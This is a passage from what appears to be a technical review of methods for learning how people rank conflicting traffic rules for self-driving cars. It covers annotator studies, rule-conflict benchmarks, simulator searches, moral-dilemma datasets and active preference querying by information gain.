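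Sixty-five people with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America then watched pairs of videos, each pair showing two traversals of one scenario, and chose the more reasonable driving. They compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 answers, or about 24 per pair. Four of the choices illustrate the design:

| Choice | Votes |
|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, or hit a pedestrian | 29 to 5 for hitting the vehicle |
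| Come far too close to a vehicle on the right, or drive slightly on the wrong side of the road | 14 to 0 for the wrong side |
| Come too close to the vehicle on the right, or to the one on the left | 11 to 3 for the one on the right |
| Change lanes, or pass close to a pedestrian who is off the road | 14 to 0 for passing close |

The second choice is the most useful for learning priorities. Helou and colleagues had drawn up an order beforehand that ranks driving on the correct side above clearance on the right, and this order favors the option that nobody chose. They suggest that people ignore a small violation of a higher rule, but people may instead rank clearance higher. Telling these explanations apart would require a second scene with the same two rules, in which the car comes slightly too close or drives far into the wrong lane.

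The fourth choice may not involve a conflict. Helou and colleagues concluded that their required distance from pedestrians off the road was probably too large, and that the annotators saw no violation in passing that close. If the required distance were smaller, the car that stays in its lane would follow both rules.

The traversals broke four of the 14 rules on average, and only about 4 percent broke none. But a broken rule doesn't always mean that rules conflicted. Some of the traversals are just bad driving, and Helou and colleagues warn that they don't represent how a safe self-driving car behaves. The rule "stay in lane" also counts every crossing of a lane boundary as a violation, even a legal one.

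About 23 traversals, or 4 percent, broke no rule. They can belong to at most about 23 of the 92 scenarios, so in roughly 69 or more scenarios every recorded traversal broke a rule. Some of these scenarios may contain genuine conflicts, but six traversals of a scenario are far too few to show that no driver could have kept every rule.

The list of rules doesn't include making progress, so a driver can often escape a conflict by waiting, as behind the parked van. This removes conflicts that exist on real roads. The design also adds some that don't, because all other road users follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. If the car stops, a vehicle behind it may drive into it, although a real driver would have braked.

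It is also hard to tell which rule decided an answer when each traversal breaks about four rules. Suppose one car comes too close to a parked vehicle, while the other crosses the center line and speeds. If people prefer the first car, they may care about the center line, the speed limit or both. A learner can separate the rules by comparing many such pairs, but it has to assume that their violations add up in a particular way. That assumption is unnecessary when a pair differs on only two rules.

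In 763 of the 1,682 pairs, more than 90 percent of the annotators agreed. In 180 pairs, they split 60 to 40 or more evenly. Helou and colleagues wanted this range of difficulty, and it helps a learner that uses the Boltzmann model. A 90 to 10 split implies a cost difference of 2.2 and a 60 to 40 split implies one of 0.4, so the votes show both which option is better and by how much. But an even split can also mean that half the annotators firmly rank one rule first and the other half firmly rank the other first, and vote counts alone can't distinguish this from two options that are close in cost.

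Some disagreement comes from the videos themselves. They don't always show clearly whether the car hit something, and viewers struggle to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. The five people who seemed to prefer hitting the pedestrian may not have noticed the collision. Helou and colleagues recommend asking annotators to comment on each choice, which would reveal some of these misunderstandings.

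### Composing conflicts from rule texts

Choosing scenes by hand takes a lot of work, and the result depends on what the researchers think of. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries. It uses language models to split these texts into single rules and label each rule with the action it concerns, such as overtaking or changing lanes, and whether it requires, forbids or permits that action. Two rules form a candidate conflict when one requires an action that the other forbids.

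Speed rules need a separate test because they contain numbers. If one rule requires at least 110 km/h on an expressway and another allows at most 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 m, no speed satisfies both, so the rules conflict.

A language model next checks whether the rules can apply in the same place at the same time. Fog and ice can occur together, for example, so a fog rule and an ice rule pass. Another model turns each pair that passes into a question, with a short story and four possible answers. Three models review the question, which stays in the collection only if all three accept it. Human experts also check a random 5 percent. The software then builds the scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, and takes four pictures from the car.

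The check for coexistence doesn't prove that the driver must break a rule. Suppose one rule requires drivers to move over for an ambulance and another forbids them to cross a solid line. An ambulance can come up behind a car on a road with a solid line, so the pair passes the check. But if the lane is wide enough, the driver can move over without leaving it. If the line ends 30 m ahead, she may be able to wait and then move over. To rule out such solutions, one has to know the lane width, speeds and distances, and search for a trajectory that obeys both rules.

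The check may also remove real conflicts. In one of the examples Ma and colleagues give the model, the first rule permits merging onto a main road and two others forbid it. The sample answer labels this combination impossible, partly because permission and prohibition cannot coexist. A model that reasons the same way about an obligation and a prohibition will reject the conflicting pairs the benchmark needs.

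Even two rules that no driver could obey together may not conflict, if the traffic code makes an exception to one of them. A code that sets a minimum speed on expressways would normally suspend it in dense fog. Such an exception is easily lost when the software splits the code into single rules, as happened when the short version of the German rule on solid lines left out the exception for blocked lanes.

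Ma and colleagues use a fixed order of priority to decide the correct answer for each conflict. Pedestrian safety comes first, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, instructions from people directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. Right-of-way between drivers, defensive driving and emergency exceptions come last. They tested 14 models that accept both images and text, mostly from 2025, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

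| Model | Single rules | Conflicts, from pictures | Conflicts, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 pro | 86.9% | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.8% | 44.0% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 72.5% | 35.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 61.7% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent. The models score only three or four points higher when they read a description instead of looking at pictures, so poor vision explains little of the difficulty. GPT-5 pro's score on the conflict level dropped to 34.8 percent when scenes had five rules instead of two. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98 percent of a sample of the benchmark's questions correctly.

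The instructions for writing these questions call for borderline conditions, in which no rule clearly applies. For example, the story should describe how the car's sensors behave instead of mentioning poor visibility. A model may pick the wrong answer because it misjudged the fog, hasn't learned the fixed order, or ranks the rules differently. If it classifies visibility as good enough that the fog rule doesn't apply, it has no conflict to resolve.

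More importantly, the benchmark tests whether someone knows a given order of priorities. It can't reveal a different order, because it marks any other answer wrong. Ma and colleagues base the order on China's road traffic law and its implementing regulations, although the questions also cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. If British drivers ranked a road marking above a sign, the benchmark would count this as an error. Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 35.0 to 60.2 percent when it trained on the benchmark, reasoned step by step and could look up the rule books. This shows that a model can learn the order, but not whether people rank the rules that way.

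Researchers could still use the scenes to learn rule priorities. They would need to verify that the driver can't obey both rules, remove the answer key, and ask people what the driver should do. The nine categories form 36 pairs, and a collection of this size could cover many of them in several countries. The near-perfect human score suggests that people would agree on most of the existing questions, but it may also mean that the wrong answers were easy to reject for other reasons.

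### Searching a simulator for broken rules

Chang and colleagues write their scenes as programs in Scenic, a language for describing traffic situations. A program can fix the general situation, such as two cars approaching a four-way intersection, and leave some quantities open. In one of their examples, the other car's speed can be anywhere between 7 and 10 m/s. Each run picks a value and produces a specific scene, so one program can generate many scenes.

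Their benchmark contains two kinds of scenes. For the 200 ordinary scenes, they listed the possible combinations of maneuvers and positions, such as a left turn with one car ahead and another in the oncoming lane, and selected combinations that differ from each other as much as possible. Every combination left out differs from at least one selected scene in no more than two features.

The other 27 are near-accidents based on collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars filed in California. A language model writes the program for each one in about 30 seconds from a one-paragraph summary of the report. People then make corrections, which are usually minor.

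In each round of the search, the software picks values for the open quantities, runs the scene with the driving software under test, and scores the result against the prioritized rules. It then uses the score to choose the next values, favoring those likely to produce worse violations. Chang and colleagues ran each scene 30 times with each of two drivers, one that follows a planned path by fixed rules and one that learned to drive by trial and error.

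The search found many violations. In ordinary scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 76.6 percent of runs and the trained driver in 96.9 percent. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the figures were 99.3 and 96.5 percent. In ordinary scenes with a pedestrian, the trained driver broke 350 different combinations of rules.

Most of these violations were probably due more to the drivers than to the scenes. If 97 percent of the runs in ordinary scenes involved genuine conflicts, hardly anyone could drive through an intersection without breaking a rule. Chang and colleagues count every run with a violation but don't report whether a better driver could have avoided the violation.

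In one example from Chang and colleagues, a car drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left in front of it. In one run, the car hits the vehicle. In another, it swerves and avoids the collision, but ends up off the road and on the wrong side. The two runs may show a trade-off between rules, as Chang and colleagues believe. But if the car could have braked in time, the violations in both runs were avoidable, and the runs don't show which rule takes priority.

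Only some values of the open quantities will produce a conflict. Suppose the other vehicle stops across the lane when the car is 5 m away, and the car's speed can be anything from 7 to 10 m/s. If the car brakes immediately at 7 m/s², it needs 3.5 m to stop from the lowest speed and 7.1 m from the highest. The car can keep every rule below about 8.4 m/s, but above that speed it has to hit the other vehicle or leave its lane.

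A search for conflicts should therefore look for scenes in which every good driver breaks at least one rule. Planners and reachability analysis can test for this, and they work better in simulation than on a driving log. The exact positions of all objects are known in simulation, so errors in the map or the recording can't create false violations. A researcher can also restart the scene two seconds earlier to see whether the conflict was still avoidable.

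The collision reports make the near-accidents more realistic, but a one-paragraph summary will rarely give every speed and distance. Somebody has to fill in the missing numbers, which determine whether the driver could have stopped. The reports also describe only collisions, so harmless conflicts such as the one with the parked van don't appear. For learning priorities, one would choose programs that together cover as many pairs of rules as possible, rather than as many maneuvers.

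### Varying one feature at a time

The best-known constructed dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, which Awad and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). In each dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can stay on course or swerve, and the choice determines which characters die. The dilemmas vary nine features, including the number and age of the characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because each feature varies separately, researchers can estimate how strongly it affects people's choices. The experiment had collected about 40 million choices by 2018.

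This design avoids the main problem with the traversals that break four rules at once, but most of the nine features have little to do with rules. A preference for saving the young over the old doesn't show whether people rank a red light above a solid line. The feature closest to a traffic rule is whether a pedestrian is crossing legally, but that rule applies to the pedestrian, not the car.

Critics object most to the assumption that the car knows for certain who everybody is and who will die. Awad and colleagues conceded that such certainty is technologically unrealistic, but said they needed it to keep the project tractable. They have a point, because three levels of probability for each of the two outcomes would have multiplied the number of possible dilemmas by nine.

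Three of them, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, have also argued, much as Goodall does, that real cars make such trade-offs statistically, through small differences in risk over many trips. This is a good reason to study the trade-offs, but a weaker one for describing them as choices between certain deaths, since people could be asked about the small risks directly.

Another objection is that a forced choice can lead a learner to infer a preference that the person doesn't have. Bigman and Gray reported in 2020 that most people wanted self-driving cars to treat different people equally when a survey offered this answer. The Moral Machine didn't offer it, so someone who rejected the comparison still had to pick a side.

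Language models have made it much easier to produce controlled variations of a dilemma. For *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) generated 1,501 short stories in which two values conflict. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges 19 values in a circle. Values close together on the circle have similar motives, while distant ones, such as seeking excitement and preserving tradition, tend to conflict.

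Schwartz also sorted the values into four broad groups, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh formed 132 pairs of values from different groups. For each pair, a model wrote about a dozen first-person stories, each ending with an open request for advice. It also wrote two short replies that favor different values, with instructions to make both defensible.

The researchers then used three models to check whether the replies really conflict, whether both are about equally defensible, and whether the wording favors one. The models also labeled the main value behind each reply, and the researchers discarded the story if a label didn't match the intended value. These filters address two common faults in constructed dilemmas, where the options turn out to be compatible or the author has made one more attractive.

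Still, the judges belong to the same GPT family as the models that wrote the stories, and one model did both jobs. If these models share a bias toward caution over ambition, the judges may not detect that a story favors caution. Each reply can also express up to four secondary values, so someone may prefer a reply for one of those rather than for its main value, although the filters make this less likely.

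Pairing only values from different groups leaves out some everyday conflicts. If a friend and a sick parent both need help on the same evening, for example, caring for others is at stake on both sides. Yet dilemmas about what people owe each other were the most common kind on the Reddit forum.

To check whether such tensions occur outside their collection, Poole and Jahanbakhsh also sampled 10,000 opening requests from real conversations with chatbots. They found a value tension in 25 percent of those that asked for personal advice, so the stories reflect a kind of conflict that people do face. But people tend to ask for advice when they feel torn, so the rate in everyday life is probably much lower.

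Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, vary the circumstances of a conflict while keeping the two values the same. They took 12 pairs of opposing values from an older version of Schwartz's theory and wrote three scenarios for each pair, set in public life, work and private life. In one scenario, a government wants to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. Each of the 36 scenarios appears under several conditions, with five versions per condition, making 1,440 questions in total.

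The conditions vary the respondent's role, the pressure or the framing. For example, the respondent may have to argue as a security official or as a civil rights activist. The respondents in this study were ten language models, and their answers mostly followed the assigned role. In 93 of 100 model-value combinations, the value scored highest when the model had to support it, lowest when the model had to oppose it, and in between when the question was neutral. This isn't surprising, because the models did as they were told, and it isn't evidence about people.

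The design would be useful with people, however. If someone chooses security as a passenger and privacy as a pedestrian, a learner that has only the first answer will get this person's priorities wrong. But the conditions would need to be simpler. The pressure condition combines a binding choice, high stakes and a lack of time, so researchers couldn't tell which of the three had changed an answer.

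These collections also concern values rather than rules. As with politeness, nobody has a violation score for "achievement", so people or models have to judge whether a conflict is genuine. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their stories to test whether a chatbot's advice can reflect a user's values. Using them to learn what people would choose would require a new study.

### Checking a constructed dilemma

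Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people rank the rule against crossing a solid center line above the rule to stay 1.5 m away from cyclists. She designs a scene in which a car is going 50 km/h. A cyclist 12 m ahead, riding in the same direction at 18 km/h, swerves around a pothole into the car's path. The car can stay in its lane and pass 0.5 m from the cyclist, or it can cross the line and leave the full 1.5 m.

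She first has to verify that the driver can't keep both rules, and her calculation has to account for the cyclist's motion. Braking at 7 m/s² without any delay, the car needs 13.8 m to stop, which is more than the 12 m available. But it only has to slow down to the cyclist's speed of 18 km/h, and it gains just 5.6 m on the cyclist while it does so. A driver who reacts instantly can therefore stay behind the cyclist and keep both rules. With a reaction time of one second, the car gains another 8.9 m, for a total of 14.5 m, and the conflict is genuine. The researcher should report the reaction time and braking she assumed, and the moment the scene starts. Neither Helou and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report such a calculation for their scenes.

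The two options should also differ only in the two rules the researcher wants to compare. If crossing the line puts the car in front of a truck, people may reject that option because of the truck. Differences that the scores don't measure are harder to notice. In one pair of videos from Helou and colleagues, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the car with the larger violation of the rule about distance from pedestrians, apparently because the other car was going much faster.

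To tell a strict order from weights, she needs more than one version of the scene. She could vary how far the car crosses the line and how close it comes to the cyclist, with five levels of each. If people rank clearance strictly first, they will cross the line however far they have to go. If they cross by up to 1 m to gain a meter of clearance, but no farther, they give a meter of either violation about the same weight. Testing all 91 pairs of 14 rules this way would take 2,275 scenes, so it makes sense to choose each scene based on the earlier answers.

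The scene also has to be plausible. People who don't believe that the brakes failed, or who wonder why the driver didn't slow down earlier, may answer a question that the researcher didn't ask. People also care about who caused the problem. Chang and colleagues describe a scenario from Helou and colleagues in which several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the default order, the car should change lanes to keep its distance, but most annotators wanted it to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the violation themselves. In the scene with the cyclist, the researcher should therefore show the pothole and the seconds before the swerve, and keep them the same in both options. She could also check whether the speeds and distances are realistic by comparing them with similar situations in a driving log, regardless of how the drivers responded.

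A scenario should include the probability of each outcome, because knowing which outcome people consider worse isn't enough to predict which risk they would take. Suppose a driver can pass a cyclist closely, with a 10 percent chance of hitting the cyclist, or cross the center line, with a 2 percent chance of a head-on crash. Someone who considers a head-on crash three times as bad as hitting the cyclist would cross the line, since 2 × 3 is less than 10. Someone who considers it six times as bad would stay in the lane. If the scenario describes both collisions as certain, both people would choose to stay in the lane, and a learner couldn't tell from their answers that they would drive differently under the actual risks. Probabilities are hard to picture, so it may help to say that 10 of 100 drivers who pass this closely would hit the cyclist.

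Finally, the presentation shouldn't favor either option. The researcher can show the two videos in random order, use the same camera angle, and describe the consequences in equal detail. She can also ask people who don't know the purpose of the study which option the presentation seems to favor. The responses don't have to be evenly split, however. If she keeps only the scenes that divide people, she loses the priorities that nearly everyone shares, which are the ones a car most needs to get right. She can also offer "no preference" and "neither is acceptable" as separate answers, because the first suggests that the two violations are about equally bad, while the second may mean that the scene needs work.

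## Choosing which conflicts to ask people about

Researchers who construct conflicts can easily produce more than people are willing to judge, and many of the later answers would be predictable from the earlier ones. In active querying, software chooses each scene based on the answers so far. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested something like this when they proposed that an agent could pose new dilemmas itself.

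The software starts with a probability for every candidate set of weights, or for every priority order. It then generates possible conflicts, calculates the expected information from the person's answer to each, and shows her the conflict with the most. After she answers, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the candidates that predicted her answer and lower the rest. It repeats these steps until one candidate is probable enough or she has answered an agreed number of questions.

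### Expected information gain

To compare questions, the software needs a measure of uncertainty, usually entropy. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes", entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit for a 50:50 answer, 0.47 bits for a 90:10 answer, and 0 bits for a certain one.

The **expected information gain** of a question is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain, on average, if the software knew the person's weights or order. An answer can be unpredictable because the software does not know her priorities or because she finds the options so close that she could say either. The subtraction leaves the uncertainty about her priorities, the only kind that makes the question worth asking.

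Suppose a person ranks three rules strictly (clearance, side and progress) and never makes errors. There are six possible orders, all equally likely at the start. Three of them put clearance above side, so if the software asks about a conflict between those two rules, the predicted answer is 50:50 and has an entropy of 1 bit. Her answer would be certain if her order were known, so there is no remaining entropy to subtract, and the information gain is 1 bit. The other two pairs also have a gain of 1 bit, so the software can start with any of the three pairs.

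Say she protects clearance and crosses the line. Three orders remain: clearance-side-progress, clearance-progress-side and progress-clearance-side.

| Possible next question | Remaining orders that favor the rule named first | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance or side, again | 3 of 3 | 0 bits |
| Clearance or progress | 2 of 3 | 0.92 bits |
| Side or progress | 1 of 3 | 0.92 bits |

The next question should therefore compare progress with either clearance or side. Suppose the software asks about clearance and progress. If she puts progress first, her order must be progress-clearance-side. If she puts clearance first, side and progress are equally likely to come second, and a third question settles the order. On average, this takes 2.67 questions in total.

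The software's questions depend on what the designer already believes. If the designer is 90 percent sure that clearance ranks above side, asking about that pair gains only 0.47 bits, so the software would start with a pair that involves progress.

### How many answers 14 rules need

Fourteen rules have about 87 billion possible orders. Each error-free yes-or-no answer can at most double the number of orders that can be told apart, so 36 answers can distinguish only about 69 billion. Finding the full order therefore takes at least 37 answers in the worst case. Merge insertion, a sorting method that uses few comparisons, never needs more than 38 for 14 items. If the conflicts came up at random, finding the order would take about 290 answers on average.

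People make errors, however. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, at random. Even if the software knew her order, each answer would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the software can gain at most 0.53 bits from each answer. Picking one order out of 87 billion takes 36.3 bits, so the software needs about 69 answers on average, even if every question is as informative as possible.

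The number would be lower if some pairs of rules can never conflict, and higher if people weigh rules instead of ranking them strictly. Suppose a researcher varies both the missing clearance and the distance over the line in five equal steps. The 25 combinations contain only 19 different ratios, because one step against one tests the same trade-off as two against two. A person who has fixed weights and makes no errors switches from crossing the line to staying in her lane at some ratio. Software can find that ratio with five questions by halving the remaining range each time. If she crosses every time, she may rank clearance strictly first or give it more than five times the weight.

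### From volume removal to easier questions

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced an early version of this loop for driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their measure, volume removal, estimates how much of the space of possible weights each answer would eliminate. The software picks the question that would eliminate the most even if the person gave the less informative answer. In the dissertation *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), Bıyık credits them with showing that this way of choosing questions has some theoretical guarantees.

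The two Boltzmann drivers from earlier illustrate a weakness of volume removal. One gives clearance a weight of 2 and side a weight of 1, and the other does the reverse. In each question, the car either falls short on clearance by some distance or crosses the line by the same distance.

| Size of both violations | Clearance-first driver crosses | Side-first driver crosses | Volume removed | Information gain |
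|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical videos) | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 m | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.5 | 0.002 bits |
| 1 m | 73% | 27% | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| 1.5 m | 82% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.31 bits |

All four questions get the highest possible volume-removal score because the predicted answer to each is 50:50. So the software could show someone two identical videos and treat her random choice as evidence. Information gain avoids this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty, so it favors questions she can answer decisively.

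*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses information gain for this reason. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), simulated users answered questions chosen by information gain or volume removal in four tasks, including driving. The software learned significantly more from the same number of questions when they were chosen by information gain. Volume removal improved a lot when users could also answer "About Equal", but learning was still faster with information gain. The extra answer probably helps because the software can then predict that people will call two identical videos equal, so there is no reason to show them.

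Choosing questions one at a time also takes a lot of computation. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) picks several at once, using a probability model that favors sets of dissimilar items to avoid redundant questions. But the answers to earlier questions in a batch can't guide the choice of later ones. With three rules, asking about all the pairs at once always takes three questions, while asking one at a time takes 2.67 on average.

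### Learning norms from demonstrations and trade-offs from answers

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrations to learn what each norm requires, and questions only to learn how to trade the norms off.

Their method starts with a separate set of demonstrations for each norm, such as helping people or cleaning. It learns a reward function from each set by training one network to imitate the demonstrator and another to tell the imitation from the demonstrations. The combined reward is a weighted sum of these functions and can include a hand-written reward for the agent's main task. While the agent practices, the software samples pairs of its recent trajectories and asks about the pair with the highest volume-removal score. After each answer, the agent continues with the updated average weights.

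In the emergency task, an agent has 75 steps in a small grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The hand-written reward covers only the time spent at the extinguisher, so the agent learns from 50 demonstrations to help people. Peschl and colleagues generated the answers to questions comparing pairs of trajectories with a formula that prefers the trajectory that saves more people, and uses time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned everything from comparisons saved 5.62 people after 1,000 answers, but spent 12 steps at the extinguisher.

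The formula follows a strict order, but a weighted sum could reproduce it because an episode lasts only 75 steps, which limits the total reward for fighting the fire.

The delivery task has 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and eight vases that break when stepped on. The agent has only 50 steps, so it can't do everything. Peschl and colleagues tried many target ratios between delivering, helping and cleaning, and after 25 answers most agents closely matched the target. More questions improved the match when the software chose them, but with random questions, 50 led to a worse match than 25. Replacing 10 percent of the answers with random ones clearly hurt the results. But even with 30 percent random answers, the chosen questions worked slightly better than random questions answered without errors.

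They also tested what happens when someone gives harmful answers. The people-helping and tile-cleaning demonstrations both avoid vases. When a simulated respondent always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases, the agent still broke fewer and fewer, because the answers could only shift weight between two rewards that both discouraged breaking them. This protection requires every reward in the sum to discourage breaking vases. The hand-written delivery reward ignores vases, and agents that gave it more weight broke more of them.

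No person answered any of these questions. The method also draws its questions from the agent's own behavior, which works here because the agent has to make trade-offs in every episode. A car practicing on ordinary roads would seldom run into a rule conflict, so the method would find few questions, and researchers would still have to construct scenes that contain the rare conflicts.

### Keeping safety rules out of reach of the answers

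People sometimes prefer behavior that a car shouldn't copy. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) mention drivers who would rather roll through a stop sign than stop. Their method uses weighted temporal logic, so no answer can make an illegal trajectory score better than a legal one.

Each rule gets a score that is positive if the car keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The method multiplies each score by a positive weight and takes the lowest result as the combined score. Positive weights can't change a score's sign, so the combined score is negative if a trajectory breaks any rule and positive if it keeps every rule with some margin.

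Suppose trajectory A exceeds the required clearance by 1 m and stays 0.4 m from the center line, while trajectory B exceeds the clearance by 0.5 m and stays 1 m from the line. With equal weights, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.5. With a weight of 0.3 for clearance and 1 for distance from the center line, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.15. The answers can determine which of the two scores higher, but a trajectory that comes 10 cm too close to the cyclist scores below zero with any weights.

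Karagulle and colleagues asked eight people to compare 50 fixed pairs of rule-keeping trajectories in each of two scenarios. The weights their method learned predicted 77 percent of the answers set aside for testing in a stop-sign scenario and 91 percent in a pedestrian scenario, slightly better than two standard methods. They then trained the methods on one participant's answers and tested them on pairs in which one trajectory kept the rules and the other broke them. The standard methods preferred the rule-keeping trajectory only 40 and 31 percent of the time, because nothing in their training data indicated that breaking a rule is bad. Including 50 such pairs in the training data raised those figures to 87 and 100 percent. The new method scored 100 percent with or without those pairs, because its design guarantees that result.

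Fifty pairs could overwhelm participants, so a later version of the method, described in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024), selects which pairs to ask about. Racing drivers produced 17 rule-keeping trajectories in each of two scenarios, which makes 136 possible pairs per scenario. The software samples many sets of weights, assigns them equal probability at first, and selects the question with the highest expected information gain. It stops when one set reaches a probability of 99 percent. With simulated people, this took a median of 10 questions in both scenarios, compared with about 25 when the questions were random.

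Eleven people then answered up to 12 questions per scenario in a driving simulator, followed by three questions to check the result. The learned weights matched 94 percent of the original answers and 79 percent of the check answers, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The check questions compared the trajectory that the software ranked best with the worst, the middle one and a random one, so many of them should have been easy. Each scenario took up to 20 minutes. At that pace, 69 questions would take about an hour and a half.

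The result also depends on how much error is assumed in people's answers. When Karagulle and colleagues assumed almost error-free answers in simulation, the learned weights matched nearly all the answers given but predicted other answers poorly. Many different sets of weights fit the same 20 answers, and under this assumption they were all about equally probable. The method worked best when the researchers assumed that the less likely answer to the closest question had a probability of 32 to 46 percent.

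In both studies, people compare only trajectories that keep every rule. This suits the goal of personalizing a car's driving style, but the answers show which margins people like rather than which rule they would break. The weights can also be misleading in a conflict. Someone who prefers trajectory A, which leaves more room for the cyclist, may end up with a weight of 0.3 for clearance and 1 for side. If the car must then either come 1 m too close to the cyclist or go 1 m over the line, coming too close scores −0.3 and crossing scores −1. The formula therefore ranks coming too close above crossing, although her answer suggests she would rather cross. This happens because a smaller weight makes a rule more likely to determine the score when all the rules are kept, but makes a violation count less when the rule is broken. To learn which rule people would break, researchers have to ask them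 about conflicts directly.

### What newer methods added

Both 2024 methods search for weights by random sampling or small adjustments, so they may miss the best ones. Karagulle and colleagues' 2025 method instead calculates the weights that fit the most answers. It removes the parts of the formula that can't affect a trajectory's score, then takes logarithms, which turn products of weights and scores into sums that standard optimization software can handle.

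The 2025 method takes its comparisons as given. In a small robot test with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the robot's route. Karagulle and colleagues present this as responsiveness, but it also means that one mistaken answer can change the behavior. The optimization can also be slow. In a test on Formula 1 data, they gave it four hours, which is far too long to wait between questions.

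Weighted temporal logic also requires someone to write the rules first. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn both the goals and their order from comparisons. They represent both as a preference automaton, which moves from state to state as it reads a sequence of events. Each state has a rank, and some pairs of ranks may have no order.

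Their example is a robot bee that may run out of battery before it has pollinated a whole garden. Its owner most wants it to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. She likes it least when the bee pollinates nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids. In between, she considers two outcomes incomparable: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flowers without starting with tulips. Incomparable outcomes differ from equally good ones because a small improvement to one of two equally good outcomes should make it the better choice, while incomparable outcomes may stay incomparable after such an improvement. A rulebook can similarly leave two rules unranked, whereas a weighted sum always produces a preference or a tie.

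This flexibility requires a lot of data. Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their algorithm is reasonably fast, and it is guaranteed to find the right automaton if the data contain certain revealing comparisons. In one experiment, they compared each sequence of events with a third of the others. The algorithm found the right automaton in 3 of 10 runs with 100 sequences and in 9 of 10 with 700. Even 100 sequences required more than a thousand comparisons, all generated without error by the automaton that the algorithm was trying to find.

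Rahmani and Fu leave the choice of questions to later work. They describe an earlier method by Shah and colleagues (2023) that selects which questions to ask. In that method, people also judge whether a behavior is acceptable at all. The method assumes that people never prefer unacceptable behavior to acceptable behavior.

| Method | Does it choose its questions? | What people or simulated people compare |
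|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, by volume removal | Driving trajectories |
| Peschl and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, by volume removal | The agent's own trade-offs between norms |
| Karagulle and colleagues, 2024, fixed pairs | No | Driving that keeps every rule |
| Karagulle and colleagues, 2024, racing drivers | Yes, by information gain | Driving that keeps every rule |
| Karagulle and colleagues, 2025 | No | Any trajectories |
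| Rahmani and Fu, 2025 | No | Sequences of events |

None of these studies asked people about genuine conflicts between traffic rules, as far as their published descriptions show. A researcher could combine the racing-driver study's method of selecting questions with constructed scenes in which at least one rule has to be broken.

### When an informative question misleads

The scene with the highest information gain may be bizarre. For the two Boltzmann drivers, the gain increases with the size of the violations, so the software will choose the most extreme scene available. If the required clearance is 1.5 m, a shortfall of 1.5 m means that the car touches the cyclist. People will answer according to the rule against hitting someone, and the software will attribute their answers to the clearance rule. To find out whether clearance ranks strictly above side, it might propose driving 200 m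 in the oncoming lane to gain 10 cm of clearance, when most people would expect the driver to slow down instead.

The simplest remedy is to let the software choose only from scenes that have passed the validity tests for constructed dilemmas. In the study with racing drivers, the choices were limited in a similar way, since someone had driven every trajectory.

Questions with nearly tied options can return late in the loop. Once a person's answers show that she gives clearance between 0.9 and 1.1 times the weight of side, only scenes with almost equally bad options can narrow the range further. Her answers to these will be close to random, and the exact ratio hardly matters to her. So it makes sense to stop when the best remaining question would barely narrow the range, even if no candidate has reached 99 percent.

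Information gain also doesn't account for how bad an error would be. A question about two rules that almost never conflict can score as high as one about choosing between hitting a cyclist and leaving the lane. Karagulle and colleagues mention an alternative by Wilde and colleagues that chooses questions by regret, which measures how much worse a decision would be with the wrong weights. Regret is probably the better measure for a car if some mistakes are much worse than others.

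A harder problem is that answers depend on circumstances that the model leaves out. Suppose a driver always crosses the line for a cyclist when the oncoming lane is empty and never does when a car is coming, but the model doesn't include oncoming traffic. If the software shows her five scenes of each kind, her answers cancel out, and it rates clearance and side as about equally important to her. If a car is coming in all ten scenes, and each answer changes the odds by a factor of e, the odds reach 22,000:1 in favor of the side-first driver. More questions of the same kind would only increase those odds. The noise tests by Peschl and colleagues don't address this, because they replaced answers at random, regardless of the situation.

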